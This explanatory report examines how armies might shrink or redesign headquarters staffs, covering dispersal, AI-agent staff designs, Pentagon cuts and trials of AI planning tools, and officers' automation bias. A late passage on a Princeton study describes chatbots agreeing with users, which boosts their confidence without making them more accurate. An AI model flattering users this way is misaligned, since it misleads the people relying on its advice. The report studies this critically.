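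The main drawback of dispersing a headquarters is that the staff find it harder to work together. Lynch admits that large posts are the best setting for collaborative planning, and says this is one reason American units keep building them. Training centres mainly judge staffs on how well they plan, and a simulated strike on the headquarters would use up scarce training time. Lynch thinks shared maps and chat can make up for much of what a dispersed staff loses. In the river-crossing example, the logistics captain could still use a video link to object to the 28 hours, if the link worked and someone had included the captain in the call. Dispersal could even increase the total number of people, since each site needs its own drivers, guards and radio operators.

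The 4th Infantry Division tried dispersal in Colorado in May 2026. Major Dave Hickox ran a small site that sent targets to the division's air-ground integration centre, a team that coordinates aircraft and artillery. Beagle and colleagues had proposed such a team in 2023 as a first test for a virtual command post. Hickox could not see the rest of the team and did not know exactly where it was. He said this would have given him a heart attack eight months earlier, but with chat it made no difference.

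That is encouraging, but the exercise was a mild test of survival. The division faced real jamming, but DefenseScoop's reporter saw only one drone in two days, and none of the dozen or so units and sites he visited reported having its own defences against drones. One electronic warfare technician lacked the equipment to check what his own site was emitting.

A staff can also stay in one place and hide there. In a town, a command post can blend into the surrounding traffic and radio noise, and Lynch suggests splitting it among several buildings linked by commercial networks. But the staff then depend on a civilian network they may not control, and a fixed site is vulnerable once someone discovers it, especially if the local population is hostile. Going underground cuts emissions and gives much better protection from drones and artillery, but it takes longer to set up, so Lynch wants the US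 Army to look into buying machines that can dig quickly enough.

A hidden staff can put its antenna somewhere else and connect to it by cable, so that an enemy who traces the signal finds the antenna instead of the people. In Breaking Defense (2023), Beagle recommended running fibre-optic cable between basements, which an army can do with existing technology. Ellis's command vehicle carried about 400 metres of cable. Cable makes a command post harder to move, though, and vehicles or shellfire can cut it. Russian units usually laid field cable between brigade and battalion posts within 24 hours of setting up, so a headquarters that moved every day would get little use out of it.

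Hickox's site could pack up or set up in about 30 minutes, and he planned to keep working on the move. That might be quick enough to escape an enemy who needs an hour to aim and fire. Lynch replies that drones overhead can go from detection to strike in seconds and that moving makes a command post easier to see. He would treat each move as a dangerous manoeuvre instead of a training requirement. Moving also interrupts the staff's work. Beagle and colleagues describe staffs constantly packing, driving and setting up, which slows operations even if the enemy does nothing.

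Reach-back moves most of the staff out of danger without abolishing their posts, and satellite links have made it technically possible. Lynch objects that the small party left near the front is still visible, so it has to hide or dig in. Reach-back depends on communications more than any of the other options, because a broken link cuts the commander off from most of the staff at once. Beagle and colleagues concede that even their dispersed command posts would make reliable communications more critical and need a lot of bandwidth. If the link holds, only the forward party has to fit into a few vehicles or a cellar, and the brigade can keep its logistics captain on the staff, working from the home station.

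## Who is cutting or redesigning staffs, and is AI the reason?

The Pentagon has cut headquarters positions and added AI since 2025, but officials have not presented AI as a replacement for the people. The proposals to replace staff with AI come from researchers, a technology company and military writers, who disagree about which officers a smaller staff should keep.

### Three staffs built around AI agents

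The most detailed designs are in *Rethink Napoleonic Staff* (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025), published in July 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. *Rethink Napoleonic Staff* describes three staffs, all smaller than today's, but gives no head counts. The Networked staff is the largest of the three and the Relational staff is the smallest.

The *Networked staff* keeps the familiar sections but makes them much smaller and gives each its own AI agent, which passes data directly to the others. In one example, a small intelligence team works with its agent to set out what the enemy might do. The agent for fires, meaning artillery and other long-range weapons, then picks target areas and checks them against the ammunition in stock. Officers review the agents' conclusions before the commander sees them, which may slow things down. An enemy who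 jams a link between agents or feeds in false data can leave the fires agent with missing or wrong intelligence. The sections may also pursue conflicting priorities, since the flat structure has no clear arbiter.

The *Relational staff* replaces most of the section staff with complete planning teams of AI agents. Jensen and Strohmeyer borrow two terms from the sociologist Harrison White, calling each team a "netdom" and the person who compares the teams' plans, probably the commander, a "switcher". One netdom might plan a defence that uses the terrain to channel the attackers into artillery fire, while another plans a strike to disrupt the attack before it begins. Each would run a whole planning cycle in seconds.

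This design depends heavily on the switcher. A commander without enough experience and education will struggle to ask the netdoms the right questions. Jensen and Strohmeyer also expect trained switchers to be scarce, so China might try to blackmail or assassinate them. Adding switchers makes the headquarters less dependent on one person, but the switchers then have to spend time negotiating with each other.

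The *Adaptive staff* is organised by stage of work (planning, execution and assessment) instead of by the traditional sections. A small group of officers instructs a planning agent, which draws on doctrine, military history and lessons from earlier operations. Its draft goes to operations agents, which compare it with the state of the units, their supplies and the enemy's likely approaches, and send back corrections. If the officers want to defend along a ridge and a river, for example, the agents keep revising that defence as new reports arrive. But a plan under constant revision can be hard to carry out. Agents waiting for updates may delay a decision, false data may spread through the whole cycle, and the commander may be unable to trace how a recommendation was reached.

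In a Networked staff, the logistics captain from the river crossing would probably stay to check the logistics agent's work, and could still point out that the fuel runs out after 24 hours. In a Relational staff, the captain's post would probably disappear, so the software or the commander would have to catch the fuel shortage. In an Adaptive staff, the operations agents would check the plan against the fuel supply, and the captain might remain as one of a few general planners.

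### How the Adaptive staff came first

Jensen and Strohmeyer recommend starting experiments with the Adaptive staff. It came first in an evaluation scored by three language models, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

The researchers loaded more than 200 texts on sociology, staff history, and American and Chinese doctrine into Scale AI's Donovan platform, so the models could look up passages before answering. They prompted each model to describe a staff based on each sociologist's ideas, list its strengths and weaknesses, and assess how it would perform against three Chinese campaigns: a blockade, a wave of precision strikes and a landing. Experienced officers then discussed the answers in three workshops of about ten officers each. Their views shaped the written assessments, but the models produced the scores.

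| Average score | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Precision strikes | 4.10 | 3.50 | 4.40 |
| Landing | 3.30 | 4.60 | 4.23 |
| Overall, as published | 3.59 | 3.90 | 4.39 |

The Relational staff scored highest in the landing scenario, which contradicts the report's headline finding that the Adaptive staff scored highest across all models and scenarios. The overall scores for the other two designs equal the average of their three campaign scores, but the Adaptive staff's overall score is listed as 4.39 when its three scores average 4.23. With the lower figure, the Adaptive staff would still come first, but its lead over the Relational staff would shrink from 0.49 to 0.33.

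Each design received 90 scores, and the differences between the averages were statistically significant, so they are unlikely to be just random variation between answers. But they do not show that a real Adaptive staff would outperform a real Relational staff. The scores were not independent tests, because they came from three models that worked with the same texts and prompts, and the models were assessing designs they had helped to create.

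The models also scored only the three new designs and no conventional staff, so their scores cannot support another of the report's key findings, that smaller staffs consistently produced more viable options faster than larger, older organisations.

Jensen and Strohmeyer acknowledge some of these limits. They call the results illustrative and ask for several years of war games, with outside evaluators and annual reports to Congress. They also give a good argument against their preferred design. Early in a blockade, a human switcher might hold back where a faster system would escalate, as Soviet submarine commanders held back during the Cuban Missile Crisis. They still choose the Adaptive staff because they expect speed and adaptability to matter more in the wider campaign.

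The sponsor and one author of Jensen and Strohmeyer's report had a stake in its subject. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office supported the work, according to the report's CSIS page. Strohmeyer was director of agentic warfare and strategy at Scale AI, which builds planning agents for the military, and had earlier run a series of experiments for the same Pentagon office. On the company's blog, *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026) promotes Scale AI's work on a planning system called Thunderforge and describes the current process as a relic of 1803. These connections don't make the designs wrong, but they are a good reason to want them tested by someone with no commercial interest in them.

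### Cutting producers and keeping challengers

*The Machine Staff*, published in War on the Rocks in October 2026, bases its proposed cuts on the kind of work staff do. It proposes shrinking the part of a headquarters that produces information and largely preserving the part that coordinates that information and is accountable for it.

Collecting data and assembling briefings take many hours and little judgement, so that work would be automated first. Software would also take over much of the merging of intelligence reports and updating of running estimates. Developing courses of action needs more interpretation. Officers would question the software's plans instead of writing their own, and the commander would still decide how much risk to accept. Part of the evidence is a trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which software produced plans much faster than human planners, though from data the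 vendor had prepared.

On this view, an army misses the larger opportunity if it gives every section an AI assistant without changing the organisation chart. It should have fewer, more experienced staff officers.

The proposal differs from the flat percentage cuts that Slim used to impose. Suppose the invented brigade has a staff of 100, of whom 60 mainly produce information and 40 mainly coordinate and challenge it. A flat cut of 30 per cent leaves 42 producers and 28 challengers. Taking all 30 posts from the producers leaves 30 producers and 40 challengers, so the staff is the same size but has 12 more people who can find fault with a plan.

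Real staffs rarely divide so neatly. The logistics captain knew that 28 hours was too long from having produced the fuel estimate. *The Machine Staff* partly concedes this when it warns that reviewing a polished recommendation is a different mental task from building one, yet it proposes starting with running estimates. A brigade that followed the proposal could keep its 40 most experienced officers and find that they no longer knew the figures well enough to object.

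The article also warns that a small staff may have nobody to spare when it loses a section chief or a network link. It therefore recommends that the Pentagon first try alternative designs in one pilot headquarters. A pilot would be easier to reverse than an army-wide cut and would test the designs with real officers.

### What the Pentagon has cut

The current American reductions began in the spring of 2025. In an order released on 1 May, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Army to reorganise for future wars. The order (Department of Defense, 2025) sets a 2027 deadline for "AI-driven command and control" at theatre, corps and division headquarters. It lists this alongside long-range missiles, drones and 3D printing. Defense One describes a separate set of a dozen moves to restructure Army organisations and shrink some of them.

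The order therefore called for both AI and smaller organisations, but as separate goals. *US Army 2025 Review* (Smith, 2026) lists the Army's stated aims as streamlining its structure, speeding up decisions and moving resources towards combat power. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll based his argument on the spread of drones, citing an exercise with more than 200 of them in a single brigade, according to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth tasks Army to transform to leaner, more lethal force*. Kirschbaum, writing for a guide to military bases, puts the cut in Pentagon headquarters staff at around 1,000. That figure needs better confirmation, and these are office posts in Washington rather than posts in the planning cells of a division in the field.

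The order also merged commands. In October 2025 the Army closed its Training and Doctrine Command and its Futures Command and moved their work to a new Transformation and Training Command. In December it set up Western Hemisphere Command at Fort Bragg, which combines Army North, Army South and Forces Command (Sampson, 2025, *Army stands up Western Hemisphere Command in major force restructure*). Driscoll's memo set 15 October 2026 as the date for formally inactivating those three commands. A merger can remove duplicate personnel and finance sections without software, but it can also leave one headquarters as large as the three it replaced combined.

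The cuts to generals and admirals have drawn the most attention. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered a 20 per cent cut in active-duty four-star officers, the highest rank, and smaller cuts at lower ranks. His aim was to remove "redundant force structure", according to Copp's *Hegseth directs 20% cut to top military leadership positions* (2025). On 30 September 2026 he raised the cut for generals and admirals as a whole from 10 to 20 per cent, with a deadline of 1 January 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hegseth confirms that the U.S. military will cut 20% of its generals* (2026). There are roughly 800 of these posts, so a 20 per cent cut would remove about 160.

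Hegseth described the cut differently in the speech itself. Gulf News' *Hegseth says US cut number of generals, admirals by 20 per cent* quotes him as saying that the Pentagon had "fired 10 percent of the generals and admirals" and removed a further 10 per cent of the posts. By that account, only about 80 posts disappear, because the Pentagon can replace the officers it fired. GAO found similar confusion in the Pentagon's earlier cuts.

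Neither version has anything to do with AI. Hegseth spoke of accountability and, in 2025, of "unnecessary bureaucratic layers". Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat and former Navy pilot, called the cuts a purge of good leaders that would take a generation to repair. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, saw possible merit in trimming a top-heavy force but wanted to see the reasoning first. AP's *Hegseth confirms the US military will cut 20% of its generals* reports that Hegseth created a new four-star command for drones and robots in the same speech, so the new command offsets some of the cuts.

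The cut in generals is closer to Storr's complaint about rank inflation than to any of the AI proposals. It removes people from the top, so a division could lose a deputy commander and still have every captain in its planning cell. *The Machine Staff* would mostly remove people lower down who compile information.

The 2026 cuts to officer specialties affect jobs closer to planning. The Army is reducing five specialties: force management, acquisition, simulations, strategy and marketing. Brigadier General Gregory Johnson, the Army's director of personnel management, told Military Times that the five have "a couple thousand" officers in total. The Army would not say how many posts it was eliminating, but other sources said some specialties might shrink by up to half. Officers have three years to change specialty, move to another service or retire if they are eligible.

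Johnson said the cuts were meant to match officers' careers to a fast-changing environment with more technology. He did not say that software would replace the strategists or simulation specialists. The same review marked space operations and operations research for growth, and he expected operations research to grow partly because of its AI and data skills.

The Army has also cut the workforce that buys its equipment by 10 per cent, partly through voluntary departures, to lower fixed costs. An Army article, DVIDS's *Rebuilding the Army Acquisition Workforce for Speed, Agility and Results*, reports that some teams ran critically short of talent while others kept more people than they needed, and that many senior experts left, as did people early in their careers. Voluntary departures make a percentage target easy to reach, but the skills the organisation loses depend on who chooses to leave.

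The Army has also declared thousands of civilian roles surplus because its new structure left them out, while trying to fill 20,000 vacancies elsewhere. It uses AI here only to help find new jobs for the people affected. The software has helped match at least 6,000 of them, according to USBE and Information Technology's *An AI-Powered Job Matching Tool and Workforce Restructuring*.

### What the Pentagon has added

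The Pentagon has given AI to a very large number of staff. Its main general-purpose platform, GenAI.mil, offers commercial language models for office and planning work. Collins (2026) reports in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* that the Pentagon has made using the platform mandatory, and that a task force under two captains places technical experts in operational units to speed up their work. In August 2026 the department added a military version of ChatGPT.

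Staff can also build their own agents for routine work on unclassified networks. Williams reports in *Pentagon workers increasingly rely on autonomous AI agents* that they have built more than 100,000, which together handle about 25,000 sessions a day. Even if every session used a different agent, about three quarters of the agents would be idle on an average day, so the number of agents is a poor measure of how much staff work they do.

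The task force's results with particular units are more informative. At Fort Campbell, it worked with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division on an agent that cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, the task force's leader said in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. The 85 hours saved each time are about two working weeks for one person. That amounts to roughly half a post if the division performs the task once a month, but almost nothing if it does so once a year. The task force recruited the cyber officers to spread the tool to others, which suggests the Army was not about to remove them.

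Agent Network's work is closer to that of a planning staff. The Pentagon announced it on 25 June 2026 as the second of seven "pace-setting" AI projects, with the Pacific, Southern and European commands as partners, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. People still make the decisions on targets (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*).

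That description covers much of what an intelligence section and a planning cell do, so Agent Network could become the basis for a smaller staff. So far the Pentagon has presented it as a way to speed up work that now needs manual coordination. The Pentagon also wants a shared network of agents, so that units don't each build their own.

Army divisions are putting the 2025 order's command-and-control goal into practice in much the same way. The 4th and 25th Infantry Divisions have been training with a new system that puts data from many sources in one place for every echelon. In *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War* (Osborn, 2026), Lieutenant Colonel Ruben Rangel of the 4th Division praises the system's speed and the quality of its information, but he doesn't claim that it lets the division work with fewer staff.

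Army Cyber Command has gone furthest in copying the structure of a human team. Its task force began in April 2026 with agents for a few jobs, such as data engineer. By October it was mapping out an entire cyber protection team of agents, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said the agents would strengthen the workforce, not replace it. People check the agents' work daily and retrain them when necessary. The command plans to let the agents do more on their own as they prove reliable, so its need for human checkers may change.

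### Other armies

Outside the United States, the link between AI and smaller headquarters varies. Britain's defence review of June 2025 recommended cutting civil service costs by at least 10 per cent by 2030 and automating more personnel, finance and commercial work. That comes closer to replacing people with software, but in office work rather than operational planning. In 2025 NATO bought a version of the American Maven Smart System to help the existing staff of its operational headquarters combine data and plan. Ukraine began replacing temporary command groups with permanent corps headquarters the same year, mainly because brigades were repeatedly placed under commanders who did not know them. In the Australian thought experiment on The Cove, the young intelligence officer stays at the table beside the AI agent.

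China has a different reason for wanting AI in its headquarters. Its procurement documents describe decision-support systems partly as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in the officer corps, according to War on the Rocks. Chinese military writers have complained for about a decade that some officers cannot judge a situation, understand a superior's intent or deal with the unexpected. An army with that problem might keep all its staff posts and use AI to help the officers in them make better decisions.

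The weakness of this plan is that a poor officer is also a poor judge of the software's advice. If an enemy sets out decoys or transmits false signals, the system may recommend attacking the wrong place, and someone on the staff has to doubt it. *The Machine Staff* concludes that Chinese headquarters would be an inviting target for deception, and advises the United States against the same approach. China's last major reorganisation of its regional headquarters replaced seven military regions with five theatre commands in 2016, before modern language models existed.

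### Ten American measures in three groups

The American measures fall into three groups according to the reasons officials have given:

| Group | Measures | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Posts cut, with AI named as the substitute | None | 0 |
| Posts cut for other reasons | Army headquarters staff; generals and admirals; merged commands; officer specialties; acquisition workforce; surplus civilian roles | 6 |
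| AI added, with no announced cut in posts | AI-driven command and control; GenAI.mil; Agent Network; Army Cyber Command's agents | 4 |

The merged commands are the least certain cuts, because merging reduces staff only if the new headquarters are smaller than the old ones combined.

Officials may not give all their reasons for cutting staff. An official who expects AI to take over a closed office's work has little incentive to say so before the software has been shown to work. The 2025 order is the most likely example, since it began shrinking organisations at once but gave headquarters until 2027 to adopt AI-driven command and control. Staff who lose colleagues in the meantime will probably use GenAI.mil for some of the leftover work. The Army could then say that AI replaced those posts, even though it cut them before knowing whether AI could do the work.

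## How well does AI do staff work, and do officers notice its mistakes?

In a 2025 US Air Force trial, the most widely cited test of AI as a military planner, software produced plans in less than a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. The Air Force also judged far more of the software's plans to be workable. Other trials have gone less well, and none of them has produced a public figure for how often officers caught the software's mistakes. An army that wants a few experienced officers to check the work of AI agents needs that figure as much as it needs to know how well the software performs.

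### The Nellis trial

The trial took place in Las Vegas in September 2025, at an unclassified site run by a training squadron from Nellis Air Force Base. It was the third in a series called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Six companies and one Air Force team built planning tools, and American, Canadian and British personnel took part. The problems included planning an airstrike, finding a new base for aircraft whose own base was damaged, and protecting a disabled Navy ship.

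In the Air Force's own account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Colonel John Ohlund, who led the series, says that the tools produced courses of action in under a minute, and that 97 per cent of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options met that standard.

These figures compare the best of seven tools with typical human performance. Henley gives no scores for the other six tools or the best human team, so the results do not show what an army could expect from an average tool. They also do not show how well a chatbot would do the job, because the teams built their tools for this kind of problem, and the Air Force has not named the companies or said which tools used language models.

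The company behind the 97 per cent tool also had to prepare the data before its software could use it. Ohlund told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026) that people and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which ranged from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missiles and jammers. The company put all the data into a standard form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages. The time of under a minute apparently excludes this work. In the field, headquarters staff would have to do it themselves or bring the company's engineers along.

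The organisers deliberately gave the human participants problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. Most participants knew air operations but not the other services' work, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual networks, and many forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing. The score of 48 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of what an experienced planning team would achieve on a familiar problem. But staffs also face unfamiliar problems at short notice in war, and software that retains all 20 pages has a real advantage in those conditions.

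"Viable" is a modest standard, which War on the Rocks defines as whether a plan could work within constraints such as fuel and the mix of forces. A viability score cannot show which of two workable plans is better. In the river-crossing example, both plans are viable once the extra fuel arrives, but the southern one exposes the brigade to more enemy fire. Henley does not give the scoring rules, the number of plans or the identity of the judges. The simulation did not fully include weather, so the organisers announced airfield closures and delays by hand.

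A viable plan can still need a lot of work. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the software's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use. He also said that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing an executable plan. If software did all 13 steps, got each one right 97 per cent of the time and nobody corrected its mistakes, about 67 per cent of the finished plans would be free of mistakes. The true figure could be higher or lower, because some steps are easier than others and one mistake may cause the next.

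### Earlier and later trials in the series

The second DASH trial, in July 2025, had less favorable results for the software. The teams had two weeks to build tools that match weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said the software generated ten options in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to generate three. But he added that not all of the software's options would have worked and that its errors were subtle, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

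In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a tool that might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud, which can hide the target from the sensor. The plan looks sensible to anyone who does not know the weapon or has not checked the forecast. A reviewer therefore needs more expertise to catch this mistake than to catch an absurd one.

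The U.S. Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, is more positive. It describes the software's accuracy as on par with people's. It also mentions one case in which 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, and gives a projection of above 90 per cent with a single adjustment that the developers had not made.

Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 per cent were valid, 90 of those 300 would be faulty. Even at ten seconds each, an officer would need 50 minutes to look at all 300, about three times as long as people took to write three options. Software could rank the options first, but the officer would then rely on the ranking to keep faulty ones off the top of the list.

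The Air Force Research Laboratory collected data on the operators' performance, workload and teamwork in this trial. The data might show how many faulty options the operators accepted, but the official account includes only the general finding that AI can speed up decisions while people stay in control.

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of AI tool in a trial called MASH. One identified objects, another matched weapons to them, and the third generated courses of action. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said early trends resembled the previous successes but that the analysis was still under way. One captain said his team completed five or six tasks in the time it used to need for one.

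| Trial | Task | Software, or people using it | People alone | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 10 options in about 8 seconds | 3 options in about 16 minutes | Similar accuracy overall; one tool 70% valid |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plan for mixed problems | Under a minute | About 19 minutes | Best tool 97% viable, people 48% |
| MASH, May 2026 | Identify, match and plan in sequence | 5 or 6 tasks an hour | 1 task an hour | Analysis under way |

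MASH is the closest of the three to real staff work, because a mistake in identifying an object can carry through to the final plan. Its missing accuracy figures would therefore be more useful than another speed measurement. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) covered a further Air Force DASH trial in September.

### A language model as corps headquarters

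In an exercise at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, 61 students spent two weeks planning a much larger operation, a river crossing by the 25th Infantry Division, according to Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026). The students acted as the division's staff and did its planning themselves. A language model played the corps headquarters above them, where the only human was a medical service officer with little experience of targeting or intelligence collection.

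The instructors gave the model Army manuals, the corps's original order and the division's briefing slides. The model used them to produce daily updates, intelligence reports and strike damage assessments. When the instructors simulated a neighbouring division that had fallen 12 hours behind, the model also generated two new intelligence questions that a good operations officer would want to ask about the gap that might open between the two divisions.

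The article does not measure accuracy. It reports that intelligence and executive summaries now averaged 20 pages, when in earlier years they had rarely exceeded three. Its author, a retired lieutenant colonel who teaches at the college, treats this as greater depth but also warns that such exercises can yield "voluminous but shallow products".

Invented details also mattered unusually little in this set-up, because the corps in an exercise is there partly to make up events. If the model reports that an artillery battery has been destroyed, the students treat it as destroyed, whereas a real corps would have to find out whether the guns were still firing. The instructors fed the model's summaries back into it, and by the third day it was projecting the enemy's movements five days ahead. In a real headquarters, that method could carry an early mistake into every later forecast.

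### Twenty people and two thousand

In 2026 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used the Maven Smart System to do targeting with 20 people, work that took a team of 2,000 in 2003. Maven combines drone, satellite and other data on one map, highlights possible targets and passes each request to the people who approve it and those who fire.

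CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* cites an earlier CSET study, Probasco (2024). CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes the same passage and links it to a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon in 2023 and 2024. The claim therefore has only one source.

Probasco's claim is narrower than the later version. She compared a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in the exercises with the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff. She interviewed members of the corps and watched an exercise in June 2023, but she gives no source for the two head counts and does not say how she or the corps measured performance, whether by the number of targets, the time per target or something else.

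The two head counts may also cover different things. Orban's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility* describes what was probably the same Iraq cell. It worked inside a much larger air operations centre on the Arabian Peninsula and covered an area of about 500 by 700 miles. The 2,000 could include much of that centre, while the 20 covers only the corps's own cell. The Iraq cell also faced real enemies, whereas the corps fired at practice targets. At least 21 companies helped develop Maven. Their engineers did not choose targets, but an army would still have to pay somebody to maintain the software.

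A substantial saving in staff is still plausible. Before Maven, analysts had to collect images and reports from separate systems, and much of that is now automatic. But the published evidence is not strong enough to support a figure as precise as the 99 per cent cut from 2,000 people to 20. That figure also does not apply to a whole staff, because finding and assigning targets is only part of planning an operation.

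The war with Iran in 2026 has not provided a better test. CSIS reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to Al-Monitor (2026), the Pentagon and Palantir, the main company behind Maven, declined to comment on its performance. Al-Monitor also reports that the targets struck on the first day included a school in a former military building, where Iran said 168 children died. Whatever part Maven played in that strike, the number of targets struck doesn't measure how many were chosen correctly.

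Army leaders hope that Maven will eventually let units make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to strike or dismiss. If 20 people split that work equally, with only one person looking at each target, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

### "The machine said it was okay"

Wilcox and Metcalf describe two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025 that show in more detail how people respond to a model's advice. The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. It ran on the Donovan platform, which CSIS also used to evaluate staff designs.

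On 18 July, students on a course for theatre army staffs played a war game set in the Pacific. The organisers had discouraged one team from using AI at the start, because of what they had seen in earlier experiments. When the organisers allowed it, the team immediately asked the model for solutions. Its first recommendation ignored limits on resources but looked sound, and the team built on it. Thirty minutes into the game, the players realised they did not have the resources for the plan. One of them still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

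The team did notice the mistake, but only after half an hour, and one member was reluctant to act on it. Half an hour is about 4 per cent of the 12 hours the headquarters has for planning in the river-crossing example, but it could be all the time available in an air battle.

In the other exercise, on 1 July, new Army strategists had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, and the model did not raise it. The lead facilitator did, having noticed that student proposals had been leaving Taiwan out since it stopped being a popular news topic.

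Wilcox and Metcalf blame the way language models work. They argue that a model can extend patterns from its training data but, however well prompted, cannot make the kind of inference that an unprecedented problem requires. One exercise cannot support so broad a conclusion. Taiwan is hardly unprecedented, and GPT-4o's training text must have included a lot about it. A simpler explanation is that the students asked the model about the scenario they were given and never asked what they had left out. The exercise does show that adding the model did not fix the students' oversight, but it does not show that the model was worse than they were, since they had missed Taiwan too.

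The students' final proposal was far less aggressive than GPT-4o's first recommendation, so people at the same college in the same month both deferred to the model and overruled it. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. Two observations with one model from 2024 show that these failures can happen, but not how often they do.

### Why a reviewer misses a mistake

Automation bias is people's tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than other evidence, including what they already know. It can lead them to follow bad advice, as the player in the Pacific game wanted to do, or to overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. The Taiwan omission might be an example of the second, though the students could have forgotten Taiwan without any software.

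Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first number or proposal one sees, whether from a machine or a person. In an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, people watched a rigged wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 percent among those who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65.

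An officer who doubts an AI's estimate can still be anchored by it and correct it too little. Suppose a unit has fuel for 24 hours and an AI agent writes that the northern plan takes 20. The logistics captain thinks this is too low and raises it to 23, which is still within the limit, so the plan goes ahead. Had the captain worked out the time from scratch, the answer would have been 28 hours and the captain would have objected.

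Experiments from 2026 suggest that the problem also occurs outside war games. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* reports a January study from the Wharton business school in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results. They relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender".

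A Princeton paper from February examined many chatbots' habit of agreeing with the user. The researchers found that a popular chatbot's default replies affected users like confirming evidence, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth". A planner who already prefers one crossing site and asks a chatbot whether it is sound may become more certain without learning whether it is.

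Defense One describes these as findings about users of language models in general, so they may not apply to trained officers whose commander will question them. Some military users trust AI too little. The War Zone mentions a test in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. Some officers in a headquarters could reject good advice from AI while others accept bad advice.

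Trust also changes with use. Nguyen began the Nellis trial as a sceptic but came to trust the tools more as she used them. That is reasonable if the tools are reliable, but it may also make people check less. Suppose one tool gets 90 plans in 100 right, and wary officers catch eight of the ten faulty ones, so two reach the commander. A better tool gets 97 right, but officers trust it more and catch only one faulty plan in five, so an average of 2.4 reach the commander. These figures are invented, but they show that a more accurate tool can make a headquarters' work slightly worse if officers check it much less carefully.

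Having a person approve every plan is therefore a weak safeguard unless that person really checks it. War on the Rocks cites research by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita on how little protection a human reviewer provides when the software's design encourages people to defer to it. Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to think through a problem before they show it to a model, so that they have their own estimate to compare with its answer. They also want trainers to make models fail in front of officers, so that officers learn to recognize the failures. Both ideas take time. Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon is taking steps to keep its users mentally sharp or monitoring how the tools affect them.

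### What newer models change

Some of this evidence is already out of date. Earlier War College experiments with staff from US Army Northern Command found that language models could not calculate reliably, reason properly about geography or remember more than a limited amount of text. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o, and AI agents can now use other software to help with all three. A current agent with the stock figures would probably not repeat the resource mistake from the Pacific game.

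Better models help less with missing or outdated data. An agent given last week's fuel figure will get the wrong answer even if it calculates correctly. CSET studied how AI might speed up ammunition resupply and the planning of daily air missions, and concluded that the main obstacle was access to data, much of which exists only in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. The company behind the 97 per cent tool at Nellis had removed this obstacle in advance.

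Better models could also make the remaining mistakes harder to find. Officers tend to question a clumsy plan, but War on the Rocks points out that coherent writing can hide a weak assumption. Nobody in these trials tested this prediction, though it is consistent with Claude's remark that the errors at Nellis were already subtle in 2025.

These trials don't cover most staff work. Summarising is probably the safest task to hand over, and the evidence for it is encouraging but informal. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, asked Microsoft Copilot to summarise a handbook and a mission report and found that it kept the essential points, though they did not score the summaries. They also found that Copilot gave different answers to the same questions on different days, so two shifts in the same command post could get different answers.

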